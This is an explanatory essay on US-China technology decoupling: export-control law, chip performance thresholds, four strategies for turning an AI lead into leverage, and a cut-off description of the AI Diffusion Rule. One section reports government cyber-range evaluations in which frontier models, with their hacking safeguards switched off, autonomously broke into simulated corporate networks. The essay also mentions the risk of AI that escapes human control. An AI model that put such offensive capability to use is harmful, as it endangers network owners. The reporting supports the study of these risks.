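# Frontier AI as a Lever in US-China Technology Decoupling

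## What decoupling means and how export controls work

The United States and China have the world's two strongest artificial intelligence industries, which developed with close ties to each other. Chinese companies trained models on American chips, American firms sold into the Chinese market, and researchers moved between the two countries. Since October 2022 the US government has deliberately cut some of those ties. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes the goal as limiting the computing power that companies based in China can obtain for advanced military and civilian AI. Success would preserve an American lead in a technology that both governments regard as a source of military and economic strength. Jon Bateman's *U.S.-China Technological “Decoupling”* (2022), a study for the Carnegie Endowment for International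 Peace, warned that cutting too many ties could damage America's own technology industry, destabilise relations with Beijing and alienate allies.

### Models, weights and compute

A frontier model is one of the most capable general AI models at a given time. Its developer trains it with software that processes vast quantities of text, images and computer code, adjusting billions of numbers, called weights, to improve the model's predictions. Training takes thousands of specialised chips and lasts weeks or months. The result is a very large file of weights. Anyone who has that file can run the model, retrain it or remove its safeguards without asking the developer.

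Training and running a model both use compute, the processing capacity of chips in data centres. Producing one answer takes far less compute than training the model, but the total grows quickly when millions of people use it or when it runs for days on one project. A company can own its chips or rent time on someone else's. Remote access means using chips in a distant data centre without receiving them.

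Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, and the developer cannot take them back. With API access, customers send requests over the internet, and the developer runs the model on its own computers and sends back only the answers. The developer can refuse a customer, watch for misuse or close an account. A government that wants to restrict a rival's AI can therefore target chips, rented computing, weights or accounts, and each requires a different kind of rule.

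Official American vocabulary shifted in 2026. In November, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that runs export controls, published a press release titled *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), which refers to "super intelligence (SI) chips and servers". These are what most people call AI chips. Researchers generally use "superintelligence" to mean an AI far more capable than any human, and the BIS wording is not an announcement that one exists.

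### Soft and hard decoupling

Decoupling is a deliberate reduction in the technology ties between two countries. Bateman distinguishes a strong sense, a complete technological separation that only a few radicals favoured in 2022, from a weak sense, the gradual trimming of ties that was already under way. Decoupling can fall anywhere between the two. Soft (partial) decoupling cuts selected ties and keeps the rest, while hard (full) decoupling cuts nearly all of them, leaving two separate technology systems. Because every industry uses digital products, Bateman expects hard decoupling to shrink every kind of commerce between China and the countries aligned with the United States.

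Bateman's *On Decoupling* (2020) preferred "disentanglement" to "decoupling", which suggests a sudden, clean break. The two countries' technologies form overlapping webs across the world economy, and separating them would break connections whose importance may become clear only afterwards. Two doctoral students at the University of Manchester, writing for the Internet Governance Project in April 2025, assessed decoupling by how much the two countries collaborate, how far each depends on the other's science and suppliers, and whether their technical paths are diverging. They found that Chinese AI work still relied heavily on American technology in basic machine-learning methods, while in robotics the United States depended on Chinese manufacturing and supply chains. Because decoupling can be far advanced in one field and barely begun in another, any single figure for how decoupled the two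 countries are is rather suspect.

European leaders popularised a softer-sounding word, "de-risking", in 2023, and the G7 group of rich democracies soon adopted it. A government that de-risks identifies and addresses dependencies that a hostile state could exploit and technologies that state could turn to military use. The term describes why a government acts, while decoupling describes how far it cuts ties. A country can de-risk without cutting any tie to China, for instance by adding a second supplier, and it can cut ties for reasons that have little to do with risk, such as bargaining over trade.

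"Small yard, high fence" is the principle that a government should strictly control a few highly sensitive technologies and leave everything else alone. Bateman reports that the phrase goes back to Robert Gates, a former US defence secretary. The principle leads to soft decoupling as long as the list of controlled technologies stays short, but it includes no criteria for choosing them. If advanced chips belong on the list, then perhaps so do the machines that make them, the memory they need and the foreign data centres that rent them out. US controls had reached all of these by late 2026.

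### Bateman's three camps

In his foreword to Bateman's 2022 study, Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, wrote that most people he spoke to in Washington wanted some separation from China, but not so much that it hurt the United States. Schmidt agreed but found this answer vague. He asked whether a partial separation would sever 15 percent of technology ties or 85 percent, and which technologies it would include. Bateman asks where the "responsible stopping point" lies, beyond which further restrictions harm the United States more than they help it. He sorts American answers into three camps.

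Restrictionists see the technology relationship as zero-sum and think Beijing usually wins, because China gains lasting strategic advantages while Americans get cheaper goods. They believe time is running out to prevent Chinese dominance, and they fear complacency most. Bateman places China hawks in this camp, along with many national security officials and some human rights advocates who object to Western companies' role in Chinese surveillance. Senator Tom Cotton, for example, proposed a "research blockade" and sweeping controls on high-end chips.

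Cooperationists hold that both countries gain from their technology ties and that an open system suits an economy as inventive as the American one, and they fear overreaction. The Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents US chip companies, argued that broad limits on commercial chip exports would endanger American leadership in chips. Some early internet engineers object on principle to governments dividing networks along political lines. On the left, Senator Bernie Sanders warned that confrontation with China feeds militarism and bigotry at home. Many cooperationists also doubt that controls can work in such a global and digital industry.

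Centrists accept that China poses a serious long-term challenge that requires some separation. They want restrictions to be few, precise and coordinated with allies, and they put more faith in domestic efforts to strengthen research, education and supply chains. They worry most about whether the US government is competent enough to carry out this approach, which requires it to map complicated supply chains, work with private companies and overcome its own gridlock.

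Bateman argues for the centrist position, though he admits that his taxonomy is crude because the camps overlap and people do not use these labels for themselves. Domestic investment takes longer to produce results than restrictions do, so he thinks restrictions should be used to gain time in areas where China is close to a unique, strategically significant and long-lasting advantage. His clearest example is 5G telephone equipment. Many countries were about to install networks that would stay in place for years, and the Chinese suppliers Huawei and ZTE looked set to build them.

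The AI chip controls that began six months after Bateman's study do not fit this test neatly, because they apply to a field in which the United States was ahead and aim to stop China from catching up. A restrictionist would reply that in AI it would be too late to act once China was about to win. Much then depends on how decisive AI turns out to be. Bateman suspected in 2022 that people overestimated its military importance, and Schmidt wrote in the foreword that he would bet against that view. Someone who agrees with Schmidt will put the stopping point much further along the scale than someone who agrees with Bateman, even if both call themselves centrists.

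A government that chooses how far to decouple may not be able to stop there. Companies, universities and foreign governments that expect more restrictions may cut their ties early, on their own terms, and Bateman fears that decoupling could spiral beyond what anyone in Washington intended. For example, in July 2020 the Justice Department announced charges against six Chinese researchers for hiding links to China's military. More than a thousand others reportedly left the United States, a number that surprised US officials. Prosecutors later dropped five of the six cases.

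### How US export controls work

Most controls on AI technology rest on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which became law on 13 August of that year as part of the annual defence bill. According to the law firm Hogan Lovells (2018), it repealed most of a 1979 act that had lapsed in 2001 and gave a permanent legal basis to the Export Administration Regulations, or EAR. The EAR govern most commercial goods and "dual-use" goods, meaning those with both civilian and military uses. Restrictionists and cooperationists can both cite the 2018 act, because Congress wrote into it that national security requires American leadership in science and technology, and that this leadership requires American firms to be competitive in world markets.

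An exporter works through the Export Administration Regulations (EAR) in steps, starting with whether they apply to the item. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Part 734* covers all items in the United States, all US-origin items wherever they are, and certain foreign-made goods. It mostly excludes published information and software, which matters for open-weight models. An item can be subject to the EAR and still not need a licence.

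The exporter next looks for the item on the Commerce Control List, where each entry has a number. In 3A090, the entry for advanced computing chips, the 3 stands for electronics and the A for equipment and components. Computers that contain such chips fall under 4A090, and 4E091 covered AI model weights until November 2026. Goods that the EAR cover but the list omits are classed as EAR99, and most can be exported without a licence. Last, the exporter checks the destination, the customer and the intended use, any of which can trigger a licence requirement. For example, exporting even ordinary American goods to a foreign organisation on the Entity List may require a licence. Bateman counted 532 China-based entries on that list in March 2022, up from 130 in 2018.

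An export licence is government permission to send a controlled item, or release controlled technology, to a foreign country or person. Under a presumption of denial, officials refuse an application unless the applicant gives them a reason to approve it. Under case-by-case review, they weigh the customer, the use and the risk without a presumption either way. Switching between the two can open or close a market without any change to the list. Huawei's treatment has depended on the product: the Trump and Biden administrations let it keep buying billions of dollars' worth of less sensitive chips and other goods, while chips for its 5G systems faced a presumption of denial.

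BIS can also act without a public rule by sending a company a private "is-informed" letter, which tells it that it now needs a licence for named items or customers. For foreign-made goods, BIS can give this notice orally, provided that a signed one follows within two working days. Other parts of the government sometimes draft BIS's rules. According to BIS's November 2026 press release, the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule on remote access.

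US export controls can apply to foreign-made products in two ways. Under the first, a product falls under the EAR if controlled US parts make up more than a set share of its value, normally 25 percent, or 10 percent for shipments to a few countries such as Iran and North Korea. Bateman gives the example of a $1,000 Japanese computer, which needs a licence to be shipped to SenseTime, a Chinese AI company on the Entity List, if it contains more than $250 of controlled American components. For some sensitive goods BIS sets no minimum share, so any amount of controlled US content is enough.

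The foreign direct product rule goes further, because it can cover products that contain no American parts. It applies one test to how a product was made and another to where it is going. A chip meets the production test if it is the direct product of specified US technology or software, or if it comes from a plant whose major equipment is such a product. If a factory in Taiwan uses American tools to make an AI chip for a customer in China, the seller needs an American licence even though the chip never enters the United States. For advanced computing chips, the destination test now covers the whole world, so any that meet the production test fall under US jurisdiction. The rule lets Washington use its strength in chip-design software and manufacturing tools as a chokepoint, a supply that one state controls and others cannot soon replace. This works only while replacements are lacking and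 foreign firms and governments cooperate.

An export can also happen without anything leaving the country. If a company in California shows a foreign engineer controlled technology or source code, the regulations treat that as a "deemed export" to the engineer's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Deemed exports*, the rule does not apply to naturalised citizens or permanent residents of the United States. Chinese nationals accounted for 44 percent of approved deemed exports between 2015 and 2019, by Bateman's figures, so in practice the rule also affects hiring.

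The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Supplement No. 1 to Part 740—Country Groups* lists China in Group D:5, the countries under a US arms embargo, along with Russia, Iran and North Korea. The State Department decides which countries belong to the group. Hong Kong counts as part of China, but Macau is not in D:5, so the chip rules name it separately. Several newer rules apply based on where the buyer or its ultimate parent is headquartered, not just the shipping address, so a Singapore subsidiary of a Beijing company counts as Chinese.

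The export control system does not set Bateman's stopping point for decoupling. Officials need only cite broad ideas such as national security to use their powers, and in 2022 Bateman judged that they had used most of those powers to only a small fraction of their possible extent.

### Main US steps, October 2022 to November 2026

Morrison Foerster sees a clear long-term trend towards tighter controls, reached "in fits and starts".

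- **October 2022:** BIS restricts exports to China of advanced AI chips and of the equipment for making them.
- **October 2023:** BIS extends the limits to chips that Nvidia had modified to comply with the first rule.
- **December 2024:** BIS adds high-bandwidth memory and further chipmaking equipment.
- **January 2025:** The Biden administration issues the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme for AI chips with new controls on model weights.
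- **April 2025:** The Trump administration requires a licence for the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed for China.
- **May 2025:** BIS announces that it will not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule.
- **September 2025:** BIS extends Entity List restrictions to companies that listed organisations own by half or more.
- **November 2025:** BIS suspends the ownership rule until 9 November 2026.
- **January 2026:** BIS moves some stronger chips for China from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review.
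- **June 2026:** The Commerce Department uses export controls to make the AI company Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which return on 1 July.
- **November 2026:** BIS requires licences for chips bound for data centres that provide large amounts of computing to Chinese companies, and formally repeals most of the AI Diffusion Rule.

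## Four ways an AI lead can become pressure on a rival

American officials, executives and analysts have proposed four ways to turn a lead in AI into pressure on China. The United States can withhold technology from China so that it falls further behind (delay), or sell it enough to keep Chinese developers reliant on American technology (dependence). It can trade access for concessions (bargaining). It can also use its better models in defence, intelligence and cyber operations, or share them with allies (direct advantage). The same export licence can serve one of these aims and defeat another, so people who argue over chip sales often have different aims.

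### Trade as a source of power

The economist Albert Hirschman gave the classic account of trade as a political weapon in *National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade* (1945). He distinguished the supply effect, in which imports make a country stronger, including in war, from the influence effect, in which a country gains power over any partner that would suffer if trade stopped. That power grows with the partner's gains from the trade and with how long and painful it would be for the partner to find another buyer or supplier. In the 1930s Germany built up this power over its smaller neighbours in south-eastern Europe, which came to need the German market far more than Germany needed theirs. The economist Barry Eichengreen, in an essay on interest.co.nz, sees the same strategy in President Trump's use of America's large market and technological leadership.

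Selling AI chips to China strengthens Chinese AI, but it also gives Washington a supply it can cut off later. Someone who worries about strengthening Chinese AI will want to stop the sale, while someone who values the leverage may want to allow it.

A country's influence over its trading partners depends on more than the size of its economy. Harvard Gazette's *When global trade is about more than money* (2025) describes a model by the economists David Yang and Ernest Liu, who tested Hirschman's predictions on modern data. They found that China has outsized influence over its trading partners, while the United States has less than the size of its economy would suggest. Their measure covers trade disruptions in general, so the United States could still have great leverage in one product, such as advanced chips.

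Hirschman studied pairs of countries, while *Weaponized Interdependence* (Farrell and Newman, 2019) looks at networks, which tend to grow around a few hubs. These hubs form because newcomers connect to whoever already has the most connections, a service becomes more useful as more people use it, and firms at the centre learn faster than the rest. Businesses build the hubs for profit, but a state with legal authority over one can watch what passes through it (Farrell and Newman's "panopticon effect") and cut others off from it (their "chokepoint effect").

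To use a hub on its territory against a rival, a state needs domestic institutions that can give the hub orders. In financial messaging, the United States and its allies could both watch banks and cut them off, as long as they agreed. On the internet, the United States could watch traffic without its allies' consent but had no institutions for shutting other states out. For chips, the foreign direct product rule gives it authority over factories abroad. The panopticon effect, the ability to watch a rival through a hub, matters more for models than for chips. An American company that serves a model over the internet can see what its Chinese customers ask for, but it can no longer do so once it closes their accounts.

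### Delay

In *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan*, Sullivan (2022), who was President Biden's adviser, listed computing, including chips and AI, among three families of technology that would matter most over the next decade. The United States had previously tried to stay a couple of generations ahead of its competitors, on what officials called a "sliding scale". Sullivan said that September that in advanced logic and memory chips it now had to "maintain as large of a lead as possible". By that standard, any sale to China that narrows the gap is a loss, even if the chip is two generations old and would have been considered harmless under the old policy. The first chip controls followed three weeks after the speech.

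Delay works only if compute limits progress in AI, China cannot make enough of its own, and nobody else fills the gap. Feith (2026), in *AI and the American Dream*, argued before the Senate banking committee in June that compute would probably decide the contest and that China could not make enough of it. Feith, a senior fellow at the Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank, said leaders at Alibaba, Tencent and DeepSeek had publicly described scarce chips as the main limit on their ambitions. He said Nvidia's leading chips were five to eight times as powerful as the best from Huawei, its main Chinese competitor, and expected that the ratio could reach 17 by 2027. He also cited an Institute for Progress estimate that in 2026 the United States would produce computing capacity equivalent to about 6.89 million Nvidia B300 chips, while Huawei would produce the equivalent of between 62,000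 and 160,000.

But Feith warned that Dutch and Japanese companies were still filling the gap by selling China chipmaking tools, parts and servicing. He thought the tools might matter more than finished chips, because they would let China make its own chips.

Critics of delay reply that it gives China a reason to build its own versions of what it can no longer buy. Jamison (2026), in *Beijing Wants to Lock Down AI. Washington Should Open It Up*, accepts that export restrictions can work for a while, but argues that the new suppliers they create tend to last. He points to a Chinese model, released in June 2026 and reportedly trained on Chinese chips, that may match Anthropic's Mythos in cybersecurity.

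Feith answers that China came to dominate solar power, batteries, electric vehicles and high-speed rail without comparable US controls to push it. Beijing wanted self-reliance anyway, he argues, and selling it chips would only subsidise the effort. This is a good reply to the claim that sales would keep China from trying. But the same industries show how often China succeeds once it tries, which gives reason to doubt that delay will last. Extreme ultraviolet lithography, the process that prints the finest patterns on chips, is better evidence for his case. The United States and the Netherlands have kept the machines from China since 2019, and China still cannot make the most advanced chips at scale.

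A strategy of delay involves no demands on Beijing. Even if China changed its conduct in every way Washington wanted, the argument for denying it chips would still hold as long as it remained a rival.

### Dependence

In July 2025, as the Trump administration let sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China resume, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick explained its reasoning on CNBC. He said the United States would keep its best chips from China but sell enough for Chinese developers to become addicted to American technology.

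The argument is that Chinese companies will buy an American chip if it is better than Huawei's, even if it is not Nvidia's best. Their engineers then write programs with CUDA, Nvidia's software for its own chips, and moving those programs to another maker's chips takes time and money. Meanwhile, Huawei loses the sales revenue and customer feedback it needs to improve. China's AI industry keeps growing, but it depends on a supply of chips that Washington can interrupt.

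Nvidia gains directly from this policy. It earned about $17 billion, or 13 percent of its revenue, from China, including Hong Kong, in the financial year to January 2025. Each Chinese engineer who learns CUDA is also likely to remain a customer. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, has lobbied for sales to China on much the same grounds as Lutnick.

Jamison also wants businesses and governments everywhere to come to rely on American AI, because a model with more users gives its developer more feedback and other firms build more software around it. But he accepts that Washington may have to deny advanced capabilities to strategic rivals, so his argument supports selling to India or Brazil much better than it supports selling to China.

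Dependence can put pressure on China only if Beijing allows it to develop. Hirschman's small states had few other places to sell their crops, whereas China has a huge home market and a government willing to pay for substitutes. The administration approved sales of the stronger H200 chip in December 2025, but China had received none by April 2026. Feith partly blames strict American licensing terms, but he also suspects that some officials in Beijing wanted to force Chinese labs to use Huawei's chips. If he is right, China was turning down purchases that were supposed to make it dependent.

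He also thinks market share in China is the wrong measure of success. With more American chips, Chinese firms could train better models, build stronger cloud services and sell both abroad in competition with American products. Nvidia would gain from the chip sales, but American cloud and model companies might lose.

### Bargaining

A government that bargains withholds something its rival wants, sets conditions for providing it, and provides it once the rival meets them. The case of ZTE, a Chinese telecoms company, shows how fast this can work. In April 2018 the Trump administration cut it off from American suppliers, including the makers of its chips, and ZTE soon came close to bankruptcy. In June it agreed to pay a $1 billion penalty, put another $400 million in escrow and replace its board. Washington lifted the ban in July.

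In July 2025, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that restrictions on H20 AI chips had served as leverage in broader trade talks with China. To bargain this way, a president needs to be free to grant access to the chips as well as refuse it.

That freedom worries people who see the controls as a security measure. If Washington will trade a chip for soybean purchases, Dutch and Japanese officials may ask why their companies should give up sales of chipmaking tools for security. Beijing also learns it can push back. According to Feith, the administration shelved its rule on companies owned by Entity List firms after China threatened retaliation. He thinks this reopened an easy way around the list.

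Feith supports the AI Overwatch Act, a bill that would write limits on chip exports to adversaries into law. The Commerce Department would have to notify Congress and certify the sale before approving a sensitive licence. This would make American refusals more dependable, which would appeal to someone who wants to delay a rival, but it would also leave a president with less to offer in negotiations.

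### Direct advantage and the entente

The United States can also benefit from better AI without selling or withholding anything. Its armed forces could plan faster, its intelligence agencies could search more material, and its cyber defenders could find weaknesses before an attacker does. Any pressure on China is then indirect and comes from facing a stronger opponent.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made the best-known proposal of this kind, which he called an "entente", in his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. A coalition of democracies would secure its AI supply chain, scale up quickly, and keep chips and chipmaking equipment from authoritarian states. It would use AI to gain military superiority (the "stick") and offer a growing group of countries a share in the benefits of powerful AI in return for their support (the "carrot"). *Amodei's AI Plan To Democratize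 China* treats the carrot as the new part of the plan, since the United States had already begun to block chips. The entente therefore combines direct advantage, delay, and bargaining with countries outside the coalition.

The physicist Max Tegmark argues in *The AGI Entente Delusion* that the plan would endanger the United States itself and is "fundamentally flawed", whatever one's ethical or geopolitical preferences. His main reason is that nobody knows how to control an AI that matches or exceeds people in every area, so a race to build one first could end with neither side controlling it. Such a race also gives the side that is behind a motive to sabotage the leader. Amodei would answer that autocracies will build the technology anyway, and that democracies with a comfortable lead can take more care. Much of this disagreement depends on whether China would slow down if the United States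 did.

Amodei has since put more weight on the dangers at home. In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, he doubts whether human institutions are mature enough for the power that AI will give them. According to The Decoder's summary, his central demand is that democracies use AI only in ways that do not make them more like their autocratic opponents.

Anthropic has a commercial interest in the entente. It competes with Chinese developers, some of which release their model weights for free, and it needs many of the same chips they want to buy. The Decoder reports that critics accuse it of stoking fears to limit competition, while others pointed to its $200 million Pentagon contract and its partnership with Palantir, a data-analysis company that works for the US government. Anthropic stands to gain from tight limits on chip sales and Nvidia from loose ones, so neither is neutral,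 but I would not discount either company's argument for that reason alone.

Early access to models is one form of direct advantage. President Trump's AI order of June 2026 invites developers to give the government certain models 30 days before "trusted partners" receive them, so that officials can check them for dangers. Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* (2026) applies Farrell and Newman's chokepoint idea to this arrangement. Because the order has no criteria for choosing partners, the leading AI firms could help decide who gets the newest models and entrench their own position, so an advantage meant for use against a foreign rival could also hurt smaller American companies.

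### What the best models can do in a cyberattack

Cyber operations offer the clearest public measure of what an AI lead is worth. The UK government's AI Security Institute tests frontier models by having them attack simulated company networks called cyber ranges. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete a range called The Last Ones, a small, weakly defended network in which the institute had deliberately left a way through.

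On 1 December the institute published results from Zero Energy, a much harder range that imitates the office network of a company doing sensitive commercial research. AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a network with stronger security controls and no planted route. The institute wanted to see whether models could find and exploit a path that the designers had not put there, according to the technical report, *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026). Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports that the institute built the range with the security firm SpecterOps over five months and that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design.

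Three OpenAI models attempted it without human help:

| Model | Completed runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. An unrelated equipment fault cut short a twelfth run by GPT-6 Astra. Both Astra models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools, which the institute had not seen in its ranges before.

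The test was easier than a real attack in several ways. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) notes that nobody was monitoring or defending the network, so the results don't show whether the models could avoid detection. The network was smaller than most corporate ones and had no cloud systems or real users. A setup error also gave the models more initial access than the institute intended, though no login credentials. The institute had switched off the safeguards that limit hacking help in the public versions. This matters less for judging what a government could do, since a state with its own access might well use a model without those safeguards.

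*Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security company Irregular, reports a smaller jump on real software and hardware. GPT-6 Astra solved 39 percent of Irregular's hard challenges, compared with 17 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol, and neither model solved any in the top "elite" category.

OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol in July, and within months its models went from failing every attempt on Zero Energy to succeeding in every completed run. The AI Security Institute allows that Sol might have succeeded with more time or better prompting. Even a short lead can therefore be valuable if it includes a jump like this, but it may not last. In July the institute found that the two leading open-weight models, both Chinese, were only four to seven months behind closed models on cyber tasks, though it cautioned that this did not predict whether open models would match the more recent jumps. To gain a lasting advantage,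 American defenders would have to use those months to repair their networks, or American intelligence agencies would have to use them to gather intelligence that stays useful.

### One chip sale under all four tests

Suppose the Commerce Department considers licensing a large shipment of H200s to a Chinese AI company. The H200 is older than Nvidia's Blackwell chips but, according to Feith, far more advanced than anything China can produce at scale.

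If the goal is delay, the department should refuse the sale, because the buyer could train and run better models than it could with Chinese chips. If the goal is dependence, the department should approve the sale if the buyer would otherwise have bought from Huawei. If the buyer purchases from both, the shipment adds to China's compute and does little to hold Huawei back. If the goal is bargaining, the department should ask what Beijing is offering in return. President Trump's plan to take 25 percent of H200 revenue brings in money, but it is not a Chinese concession. If the goal is direct advantage, the main questions are whether American or allied data centres would have used the same chips, and whether the buyer's models would help China's armed forces or hackers.

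Adjusting the number of chips sold to China does not easily resolve the conflict between delay and dependence. A few thousand chips would barely affect China's progress, but they would not take much business from Huawei either. A shipment large enough to keep China's developers on Nvidia's chips might also help them catch up. A compromise is possible only if some number keeps them on Nvidia's chips without helping them catch up, and neither Lutnick's argument nor Feith's establishes what that number is.

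In 2025 the administration moved between these aims. It blocked the H20 in April, allowed it in July and approved the H200 in December. Each decision makes sense under at least one of the four approaches, but together they gave Beijing little idea of what it would have to do to keep or lose its access.

### When a threat works

A simple calculation shows what leverage requires. Suppose Washington threatens to cut off a supply unless Beijing makes a concession. Let *L* be China's loss from the cut-off and *C* the cost of conceding. Let *p* be the chance, as Beijing sees it, that Washington cuts the supply if Beijing refuses, and *q* the chance that Washington cuts it even if Beijing gives in. Refusing then costs Beijing *pL* on average, and conceding costs *C + qL*. Beijing does better to concede only if

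(*p* − *q*) × *L* > *C*

Suppose a cut-off would cost China $10 billion. If Beijing puts *p* at 80 percent and *q* at 30 percent, it should accept a concession costing up to $5 billion. If it expects the cut-off whatever it does, it should concede nothing.

The loss *L* depends on how far ahead the American product is of the next best one, and on how long China needs to replace it. By Feith's figures, the gap in chips is wide, and lithography machines have proved very slow to replace. A threat to cut off models is weaker, because a Chinese company that loses access to an American model can switch to a Chinese one that is only months behind.

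The threat also has to be believable, which depends on how much carrying it out would hurt the country making it. Washington can more easily carry out a cut-off that hurts China much more than it hurts American firms. If Nvidia would lose billions of dollars, or China could retaliate by restricting something American factories need, Beijing may doubt that the ban will last. Nvidia's H20 chip returned to the market three months after the administration blocked it, which gave Beijing some reason for doubt.

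For bargaining to work, Beijing has to believe that a concession will keep the chip supply open, and the run of new American restrictions since 2022 suggests it won't. Sullivan's doctrine makes the problem worse, because a government that wants the largest possible lead always has a reason to cut China off. The goals of delaying China and bargaining with it therefore conflict even when no chips are sold.

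Once Washington has cut a tie, it can no longer threaten to cut it, because China has already suffered the loss and refusing a demand will not add to it. In the calculation, *p* and *q* are now equal, and the left side is zero. Washington can still offer to restore the supply, as it did with ZTE, but the offer loses value as China develops substitutes. ZTE had no time to find any, but a Chinese AI industry that had spent five years moving to Huawei's chips might not want Nvidia's back, especially if it expected another ban.

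After hard decoupling, the United States could no longer make this kind of threat, because it would have no technology ties left to cut. Soft decoupling would leave some ties in place, and cutting one may even make threats against the others more believable. Farrell and Newman warn, however, that states can overuse their control of hubs, and that targets respond. If China concludes from one cut that the rest will follow, it will start replacing the remaining American supplies while it can still buy them.

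## How the United States limits chip sales to China

Washington has put more pressure on chips than on any other part of China's AI industry, mainly because chips are easier to control. Chips are physical objects, so officials can count how many a company buys and stop shipments at the border. By contrast, anyone who obtains a model's weights can copy them quickly, and anyone can use a new training method once it is published. Chips also become outdated within a few years, so a developer who wants to keep up has to go on buying them.

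Very few firms can supply the chips that train and run large models. Nvidia designs most of them, TSMC in Taiwan manufactures them, and three companies (SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron) make nearly all the high-speed memory used with them. In *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026) compared the best data-centre chips from Nvidia, AMD and Intel year by year up to 2025 and found that Nvidia's lead was narrowing, but not enough to cause a major shift in the market. Nvidia, AMD and Intel are all American, so the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can limit much of the world's supply through domestic firms.

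BIS can't simply ban "AI chips", because similar processors run video games and weather models. It needs a numerical threshold to separate the chips it wants to restrict from the rest.

### Total processing performance

That number is total processing performance, or TPP. It equals the operations a chip can perform each second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of each operation:

TPP = trillions of operations per second × bit length

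Bit length is the number of binary digits a chip uses to store each number it processes. Shorter numbers are less precise but quicker to process, and a typical AI chip performs about twice as many 8-bit operations per second as 16-bit ones. Multiplying operations per second by bit length cancels this out, so a chip gets about the same score in either format. If the scores differ, the highest one counts. The rules also ignore "sparsity", a shortcut that lets a chip skip zeros and doubles the speed its maker can advertise.

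Nvidia's H100, which came out in 2022, performs about 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second without sparsity. Its TPP is therefore 989 × 16 = 15,824, more than three times the threshold of 4,800 that BIS has used since 2022. The same calculation for other chips, from the makers' published specifications, gives:

| Chip | 16-bit operations per second (trillions) | TPP | Multiple of 4,800 | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) |
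|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia A100 | 312 | 4,992 | 1.04 | about 2,000 |
| Nvidia H100 | 989 | 15,824 | 3.3 | 3,350 |
| Nvidia H200 | 989 | 15,824 | 3.3 | 4,800 |
| Nvidia H20 | 148 | 2,368 | 0.49 | 4,000 |
| AMD MI325X | 1,307 | 20,912 | 4.4 | 6,000 |
| Nvidia B200 (Blackwell) | 2,250 | 36,000 | 7.5 | about 8,000 |

The H200 has the same TPP as the H100 because Nvidia kept the processor and improved the memory, which TPP does not measure.

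A second measure, performance density, divides TPP by the area of the chip in square millimetres, counting only the parts made with advanced transistors. The H100 measures 814 square millimetres, so its density is about 19.4. BIS added this measure because, under a TPP limit alone, a manufacturer could split a powerful chip into several small ones, each under the limit, for the buyer to combine. The small chips would still exceed a density limit.

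### The rules of 2022 and 2023, and the chips that fitted them

The October 2022 rule restricted a chip only if it scored at least 4,800 on the measure of computing power that BIS later named total processing performance (TPP) and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. The data-rate threshold was aimed at training, in which thousands of chips work on one model and constantly pass results to each other.

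Nvidia's A100 reached the thresholds for both computing speed and link speed, so Nvidia made a version for China, the A800, with the same computing speed and a slower link of 400 gigabytes per second. It slowed the H100's link in the same way to make the H800. The H800's computing speed was more than three times the threshold, but the chip was legal because its link was slow enough.

In October 2023 BIS dropped the link-speed test. The main limit now covered any chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more, as well as data-centre chips with a TPP of at least 1,600 and a performance density of at least 5.92. A second band covered somewhat weaker data-centre chips, with either a TPP of at least 2,400 and a density of at least 1.6, or a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 3.2. The A800 and H800 were now over the limit.

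Nvidia responded with the H20. Its TPP of 2,368 is just over 1 percent below 2,400, and its density of about 2.9 is below 3.2, so it fell outside both bands. Nvidia cut the computing speed to less than a sixth of the H100's but made the memory faster, which no rule prevented.

### Why memory bandwidth matters

Memory bandwidth is how fast a chip can move data between its memory and its processor. It matters most when a language model is generating text, because the model produces one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and the chip has to read the model's weights from memory again for each token.

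A model with 70 billion one-byte weights takes up 70 gigabytes, and a chip serving a single user must read all the weights to produce each token. An H100 can read 3,350 gigabytes per second, so it can produce at most about 48 tokens per second. The maximum is about 57 for the H20 and 69 for the H200. The H20 is therefore faster than the H100 on this task, though its total processing performance (TPP) is only 15 percent as high.

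The advantage shrinks when a chip serves many users at once, because it can produce a token for each user from one reading of the weights, which gives the processor more work per reading. Training also depends more on computing speed than running a finished model does, so a limit based on TPP alone restricts training more tightly.

Memory has also become scarcer relative to computing speed. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that the 16-bit speed of Nvidia's data-centre chips doubled every 1.43 years, while memory size and bandwidth took more than three years to double. At those rates, computing speed grows about 127-fold in a decade and memory bandwidth about eightfold. So a chip with modest computing speed and very good memory, like the H20, is more useful than one would expect from its TPP.

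### The AI Diffusion Rule and the H20 deal

In January 2025, a week before leaving office, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which limited chip sales to most of the world. It had two purposes: to stop chips from reaching China through other countries, and to keep the largest AI data centres in the United States and allied states. It sorted countries into three tiers:

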